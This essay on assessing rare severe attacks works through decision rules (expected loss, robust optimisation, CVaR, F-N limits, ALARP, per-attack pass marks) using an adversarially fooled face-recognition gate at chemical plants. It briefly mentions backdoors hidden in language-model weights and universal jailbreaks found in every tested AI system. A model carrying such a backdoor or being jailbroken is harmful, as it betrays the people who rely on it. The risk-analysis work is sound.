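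A virus scan will not find a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such a backdoor, which contains no malicious code, from malware in a model file, which runs when somebody loads the file.

If the manufacturer can't get good evidence about a supplier, it can still limit what that supplier could do alone. For example, if a badge reader from another company also had to approve each entry, an intruder who has only the pin couldn't get in.

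## Weighing a rare severe attack against the average failure rate

The assessor has one result that favors approving the gate and another that weighs against it. The gate admitted nobody in 30,000 trials with ordinary strangers, but a printed pattern opens it on 20% of attempts. Several rules can turn such results into a decision, but they don't all lead to the same one.

To compare ordinary failures with a rare attack, suppose strangers make 100,000 attempts a year across the 200 plants, mostly by mistake. The clean trials support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, so at most about ten attempts succeed. If each successful attempt costs €10,000 in searches and lost production, ordinary failures cost at most €100,000 a year. A capable attacker who chooses one plant gets ten tries with the pattern, and one success costs €50 million. Let *q* be the probability that such an attacker appears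 in a given year.

### Expected loss

The simplest rule multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results:

$$E = n\,p\,c + q\,\big[1-(1-s)^k\big]\,C.$$

The first term covers *n* ordinary attempts, each with failure probability *p* and cost *c*. In the second term, *s* is the success rate per try, *k* is the number of tries and *C* is the cost of a successful attack. Ten tries at 20% give an 89% chance of at least one success, so the expected attack loss is about €44.6 million × *q*. This exceeds the €100,000 of ordinary losses when *q* is above about 1 in 450.

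The argument for always choosing the option with the lowest expected loss is that it tends to minimize total harm over many independent decisions. This rule also lets the assessor compare a safeguard's benefit with its price.

But the result depends mostly on *q*, which nobody has measured and about which reasonable people could disagree by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, the laboratory's 100 attack trials leave a plausible range of 13% to 29% for *s*, which puts the loss from one attacker between about €38 million and €48 million.

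The rule also treats one €50 million disaster like 5,000 separate losses of €10,000, although a company might survive the small losses but not the disaster. Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that the assessor should assign the disaster a higher cost, but the assessor then has to make the hard judgement when setting *C*.

### Worst case

A cautious assessor could ignore *q* and choose the decision *d* whose worst outcome is least bad:

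$$\min_d\ \max_a\ L(d,a),$$

where *a* is any attack the assessor considers possible and *L* the resulting loss. This suits attackers, who look for the worst outcome on purpose, and it needs no guess about how many of them exist.

Taken literally, though, the rule can't rank the options. An intruder could also bribe a guard or steal a key card, so the worst outcome is a €50 million loss whatever the plants install.

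Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend a milder version called robust optimisation. The assessor lists all the probabilities that fit the evidence, which form an "uncertainty set" *U*, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable of them:

$$\min_d\ \max_{P\in U}\ E_P\big[L(d)\big].$$

Suppose *q* could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, and a separate badge reader would stop nine in ten attackers for €200,000 a year. The table includes ordinary losses and the cost of the badge reader.

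| | Yearly cost if *q* is 1 in 10,000 | Yearly cost if *q* is 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | €104,000 | €2.3 million |
| Gate with badge reader | €300,000 | €0.5 million |

Under the robust rule, the reader is the better choice. If attackers turn out to be very rare, the plants will have spent almost €200,000 a year more than they needed to, but they avoid a much larger loss if attackers are common. If the assessor had set the upper end of the range below 1 in 200, the same rule would have favoured the gate alone, so the file should include the basis for the upper end.

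### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure used in finance, falls between the average and the worst case. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, start from value at risk, the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed, with a chosen probability β, often 90%, 95% or 99%. CVaR is the average loss beyond that amount. With β at 99%, it is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes.

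They showed that one formula gives the measure without calculating value at risk first:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,E\big[\max(L-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At *q* = 1%, a successful attack happens in about 0.89% of years. The minimum is at α = 0, where the formula gives 100 × 0.0089 × €50 million, or about €44.6 million. The table excludes ordinary losses.

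| Yearly attack probability *q* | Expected attack loss | 99% value at risk | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | €4,500 | €0 | €0.45 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €45,000 | €0 | €4.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | €0.45 million | €0 | €44.6 million |
| 1 in 10 | €4.5 million | €50 million | €50 million |

The 99% value at risk is zero in the first three rows because more than 99% of years pass without a successful attack. A manufacturer could therefore quote a value at risk of zero for a gate even though a successful attack on it may cost €50 million. CVaR shows this tail risk, which is the best reason to use it.

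The original paper assumes that losses vary smoothly, but the gate's attack loss jumps from nothing to €50 million. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by the same researchers, covers losses that jump. Here, the worst 1% of years consists of all the years with a successful attack (0.89%) and enough loss-free years to make up the remaining 0.11%. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls this step splitting the "atom" of probability. Averaging only the years with a loss would give €50 million, which is too high.

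CVaR still requires an estimate of *q*. As long as *q* is below about 1 in 90, the gate's 99% CVaR is 100 times the expected attack loss, so any percentage error in *q* produces the same percentage error in CVaR. CVaR also depends on the choice of β. At *q* = 1%, a 95% CVaR would be only €8.9 million.

Estimating CVaR from past years is also unreliable. Even if *q* is 1%, a 100-year record has about a 41% chance of containing no successful attack, which would make the estimate zero. CVaR is more useful for showing a plant's managers how large the losses could be in a bad year, under a stated assumption, than as a pass mark.

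### Limits that tighten as harm grows

Safety engineers often plot a frequency–severity curve, also called an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart:

$$F(N)\le \frac{K}{N^{a}}.$$

*K* sets the overall strictness of the limit, and *a* sets how fast it tightens as accidents get worse. If *a* is 1, an accident ten times as bad must be ten times as rare, and if *a* is 2, it must be 100 times as rare. D.J. Rasbash found signs of such an aversion to catastrophe in statistics on fatal fires and used it to derive stricter safety requirements for communities.

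The same limit can be applied to financial losses. Suppose the assessor accepts ten losses of €10,000 a year and extends the limit from there to losses of €50 million.

| *a* | Highest acceptable frequency of a €50 million loss | How far the gate exceeds it at *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 500 years | 4.5 times |
| 1.5 | once in 35,000 years | about 300 times |
| 2 | once in 2.5 million years | about 22,000 times |

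The gate fails in every row, but the acceptable frequency differs by a factor of 5,000 between the first row and the last. The assessor cannot determine the right value of *a* by calculation.

British safety regulation divides risks into three regions instead of using a single threshold. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the regions as unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle one where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The approach builds on a 1992 document about nuclear power stations that defined the three regions, according to the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which is for sites with major accident hazards. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry.

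In the middle region, the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a formula, the operator can reject a measure only if

$$\text{cost} > g\times\text{reduction in expected loss},$$

where *g* is greater than 1. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", so *g* should be larger for a toxic release than for a broken arm. The badge reader reduces the expected attack loss by about €40 million × *q*. In a plain comparison of cost and benefit, with *g* at 1, it is worth €200,000 a year if *q* is at least 1 in 200. With *g* at 10, 1 in 2,000 is enough.

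Brown and Cox object that F-N curves suit hazards that strike at random, like earthquakes, but not attackers who study the defences. A frequency limit is little help to someone who doesn't know how often attacks will happen. This objection applies less to the practicability test, because some good safeguards, such as an alarm shared between plants, may be cheap enough to pass it at almost any plausible *q*.

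### A separate pass mark for attacks

Under this rule the gate has to pass two tests, and a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in the other:

$$p\le p_{\max}\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-s_a)^k\le T\ \text{ for every attack type } a.$$

*T* is the highest acceptable chance that a capable attacker gets in. The rule needs no estimate of *q*, and adding ordinary trials cannot dilute the result. The gate's 89% would fail under any sensible limit. The FIDO Alliance's biometric scheme also sets a limit for each type of attack, though per transaction rather than per attacker.

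One way to set *T* is to decide how large an average loss is tolerable each time a capable attacker turns up, then divide it by the loss from a successful attack. If the tolerable loss is €500,000 and a success costs €50 million, *T* is 1%. *T* then tightens as harm grows, as an F-N limit does, but nobody has to estimate a frequency. If the same gate guarded a warehouse where an intrusion costs €50,000, *T* would be above 100%, so the assessor could do without a separate threshold.

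The number of tries has a large effect on how much testing this takes:

| Tries before somebody stops the attacker | Highest success rate per try for *T* = 1% | Clean attempts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 600, three at each of 200 plants | 1 in 60,000 | 180,000 |

At 1,000 attempts a day, a laboratory could finish 3,000 attempts in three days, but 180,000 would take about six months for just one pattern. A shared alarm that stops an attacker early is therefore worth having even if its only benefit is that the evidence takes less time to gather.

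The mark covers only the attacks that the testers tried, so it is at most as good as their search. If no attacker could reach the system's inputs, the mark can be wasteful, and the assessor should leave it out.

If attackers can reach a product and it could cause a disaster, the separate mark should be applied first. Expected loss and the practicability test can then help choose among the safeguards that would meet that mark. With this order, a bad guess about *q* might lead the plants to buy the wrong safeguard, but it can't get a dangerous gate approved.

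### When 200 gates share one weakness

The calculation so far involves one attacker at one plant. Now suppose attackers use the pattern at all 200 plants, with ten tries at each. The table compares this case with 200 gates of different designs that are equally weak, each with an independent 1% chance of an attack in a given year.

| | 200 different gates, independent attacks | One shared pattern, 1% chance of attacks everywhere |
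|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | €89 million | €89 million |
| Years without a successful attack | 17% | 99% |
| Ten or more plants breached | less than once in 60,000 years | once in 100 years |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | about €310 million | €8.9 billion |

Both columns have the same average. With independent gates, there are one or two intrusions in a typical year and six in a very bad year. With a shared pattern, there are none for about a century, and then attackers breach almost 180 plants at once.

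Averaging normally makes a large group predictable because bad luck at one site cancels good luck at another. If each of *n* sites has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

$$n\sigma^2\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when ρ is zero. For the shared pattern, ρ is about 0.89, so the bracket is about 178 and the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about 13 times what it would be with independent gates. Covering 200 copies of one gate therefore spreads an insurer's risk much less than covering 200 different gates.

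Shared weaknesses also make a common risk formula less reliable. Many risk methods multiply the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm if it does (consequence). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) notes, among other faults, that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among these components and that the resulting risks can't simply be added together.

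At the gates, publishing a pattern raises both the threat (the chance of an attack) and the vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds). Suppose that in half of all years no pattern is public, the threat is 0.1% and the vulnerability is 10%. In the other half, a pattern is public, the threat is 20% and the vulnerability is 90%. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability gives a 5% chance of a successful attack per year, but the true figure is 9% because both are high in the same years.

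The manufacturer could reduce the correlation by using different face-matching models at different plants. Attackers who want to breach every plant would then need several patterns. But a saboteur who needs to breach only one plant could choose the one with the weakest model, so mixing models could make that attack easier. An alarm that locks all the gates after a confirmed attack helps against both kinds of attack, provided that attackers can't deliberately set it off to close all 200 plants.

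### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended using expected consequences as a first indicator of terrorism risk. According to Brown and Cox, Ezell and colleagues hold that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the risk is terrorism, a natural hazard or a machine failure.

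Brown and Cox reply that attackers may react to the estimate. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If the attackers know the ranking and avoid both the attacks that the defender expects and those that seem hopeless, they will choose the one in the middle, which makes the ranking wrong. If they are unsure what works and copy the top entry, the ranking comes true because they followed it, and a random list would have been just as accurate. The manufacturer should therefore be careful about who sees the ranking of weaknesses in the gate's file.

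Secrecy doesn't solve the whole problem, because attackers may also know more than the defender. Brown and Cox imagine attackers who will use whichever of two plans is more likely to work. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these figures, assuming that attackers choose A if they find that both plans will work.

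| What the attackers can find out beforehand | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who considers only the 30% and 60% figures will protect against B. That is the right choice if the attackers learn nothing beforehand, but a bad mistake if they can test both plans. Someone who buys a second-hand gate can test patterns on it at home, so the assessor should assume that attackers will know which pattern works before they travel to a plant.

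Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox give this invented example:

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups of attackers. The defender looks four times as vulnerable to A in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used A. If the defender strengthens the defence against A and the attackers switch to B, the success rate roughly doubles within each group. A plant operator who counted past intrusions by printed pattern and by mask could misjudge the two attacks in the same way.

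Barry Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, respond that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They also quote an evaluation of a US military research system for predicting crises, which found that naive models relying on past events came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy but missed every new conflict. A forecast of "no attack next year" at the gates would likewise be right 99% of the time if *q* were 1%.

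Brown and Cox argue persuasively that a single figure for *q* deserves little trust. But their counterexamples don't show how often the usual method goes wrong, and Brown and Cox accept that it gives the right answer when attackers can't learn much in advance. They also don't think it's impossible to model what attackers might find out.

The assessor can often decide without settling on one value of *q*. One way is to set bounds on *q* and check whether the decision changes between them. As *q* goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the gate's expected attack loss ranges from about €4,500 to €2.2 million, so it could be far below or far above the ordinary loss. Approving the gate because ordinary losses seem larger would therefore be unsafe.

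The assessor can instead calculate a break-even value, the *q* at which the decision would change, and then ask whether the true value could plausibly be on the other side. An article quoted in Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* uses this method. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which the article treats as the point where a risk becomes unacceptable. Judging whether a 35-fold rise is plausible is easier than predicting next year's deaths.

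For the badge reader, the break-even value is 1 in 200 a year across all the plants. To omit the badge reader, a manufacturer would have to argue that a capable attacker will appear less than once in 200 years across all 200 chemical plants, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

Attack potential can't replace *q* either, but it narrows down who could carry out the attack. If only an expert with a month and a confidential document can open the gate, the assessor can ask how many such people have a reason to. Cox also recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence. These models require assumptions about what attackers want, which may be easier to justify than an estimate of how often they attack.

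### What refusal costs

An assessor who required systems to resist every attack would reject most complex models, including some that would save lives. Even the best image classifier on RobustBench gets more than a quarter of slightly altered pictures wrong, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their calculations, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Their report, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, estimates that not waiting could save hundreds of thousands of lives over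 30 years.

A rough calculation suggests that automated cars that are 10% safer on average could still save lives overall, even if a rare attack hit the whole fleet. About 35,200 people died on US roads in 2015, so a 10% reduction would save about 3,500 lives a year if every car were automated. A single attack that killed as many people as died that year would have to happen more than once a decade to outweigh that benefit.

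The gate has no such record of lives saved, but refusing it has costs too, because the plants still need some way to check who comes in. Suppose guards compared faces with badges instead and wrongly admitted one stranger in 1,000, which would cost €1 million a year. They would notice a strange printed shirt, but an attacker with a forged badge would get one try and succeed 30% of the time, for an expected loss of €15 million × *q*. Compared with the guards, the gate saves €900,000 a year on ordinary strangers and adds about €30 million × *q* in expected losses from attacks. The gate is the better choice if *q* is below about 3%.

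That condition is much easier to meet than the 1 in 450 at which attack losses overtake ordinary ones. An assessor who compares the gate with a perfect entrance instead of the real alternative will therefore refuse approval too often. But the manufacturer can't rely on this comparison to make its case, because the plants could also use the gate with a second check.

### Choosing a decision for the gate

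The assessor has four decisions available, and each needs different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Where it fits the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | A good search found no attack above the mark, or a success would do little harm | Warehouses where an intrusion costs €50,000 |
| Approve with limits or safeguards | The weakness is known, and tests of the whole system show that the safeguards bring it below the mark | Chemical plants, once all the changes below have passed their tests |
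| Retest | The search was weak, the laboratory tested only part of the system, or the model has changed | The gate after retraining |
| Refuse | A severe attack works, and no tested safeguard stops it well enough | Chemical plants, with the gate as submitted |

At a warehouse, a capable attacker would cause an average loss of about €45,000. Even if one appeared every year, the average yearly loss would be below the €100,000 limit on ordinary losses, so the printed pattern is no reason to refuse the gate there.

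The manufacturer could make three changes at the chemical plants. It could lock out anyone who fails twice and alert the other plants. It could add a badge reader from another company, which an attacker defeats one time in ten. It could also retrain the model until the best pattern works on only 2% of tries. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time, if the face check and the badge reader fail independently.

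| Version of the gate | Chance that a capable attacker gets in | Average loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted, ten tries | 89% | €44.6 million |
| Two tries and a shared alarm | 36% | €18 million |
| With the badge reader as well | 3.6% | €1.8 million |
| With the retrained model as well | 0.4% | €0.2 million |

Only the last version meets the 1% threshold. Retraining alone would not be enough, because ten tries with a 2% chance of success each would still give an attacker an 18% chance of getting in. Limiting the number of tries is the cheapest change, and it alone removes more than half of the loss.

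The assumption of independence needs checking, because a former employee who kept a working badge would pass the badge reader every time. That attacker would have a 4% chance of getting in, which is too high for approval. The approval should therefore require plants to cancel badges on the day somebody leaves, and testers should include an attacker with a valid badge.

The 2% figure also needs evidence. After retraining, testers should look for the best new pattern instead of repeating the old one. If the new pattern fails in every one of 150 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 2%.

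Limits on use work only if somebody enforces them. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, a product's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions and sales material. The manufacturer can therefore state that the gate is for use in chemical plants only when a badge reader is connected. But a busy plant might ignore that condition when the reader breaks. It would be safer if the gate's software kept the barrier shut whenever it received no signal from the reader, as long as fire crews have another way in.

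### What should reopen the approval

An approval depends on assumptions that can fail, even if the gate itself never changes. The assessor should list them in the approval together with the event that would show each one to be wrong:

- Somebody publishes or sells a working pattern, or the confidential document about the model leaks.
- The manufacturer retrains the model or changes the camera, the liveness check or the limit on tries.
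- A plant starts storing a more dangerous chemical, which raises the cost of a success and lowers the acceptable chance of one.
- In a drill, testers get past the badge reader more often than one time in ten.
- A new search method finds patterns that the original testers missed.
- A plant confirms a real attempt.

A single confirmed attempt can greatly change the estimate of *q*. Suppose the assessor thought 1% and 10% a year were equally likely. If a capable attacker appears in the first year, the probability that the true figure is 10% rises from 50% to 91%. An approval that depended on *q* being near 1% would no longer be well supported.

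An approval can be reopened without being withdrawn. If the leaked document only makes it quicker to design a pattern, a new search may be enough. A published pattern that opens the gate is more urgent, because anybody can copy it while the laboratory is still testing. CEN-CENELEC's draft has clauses on reviewing information and taking action after a product is on the market. It also has clauses on updating the criteria for acceptable residual risk, so a review could change the pass mark too.

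Some of these events may go unnoticed, so the approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the manufacturer repeats the search for attacks. The approval should name the person who can switch off the face check at all 200 plants on the same day. Each plant should have enough trained guards to check badges by hand until a tested fix arrives.
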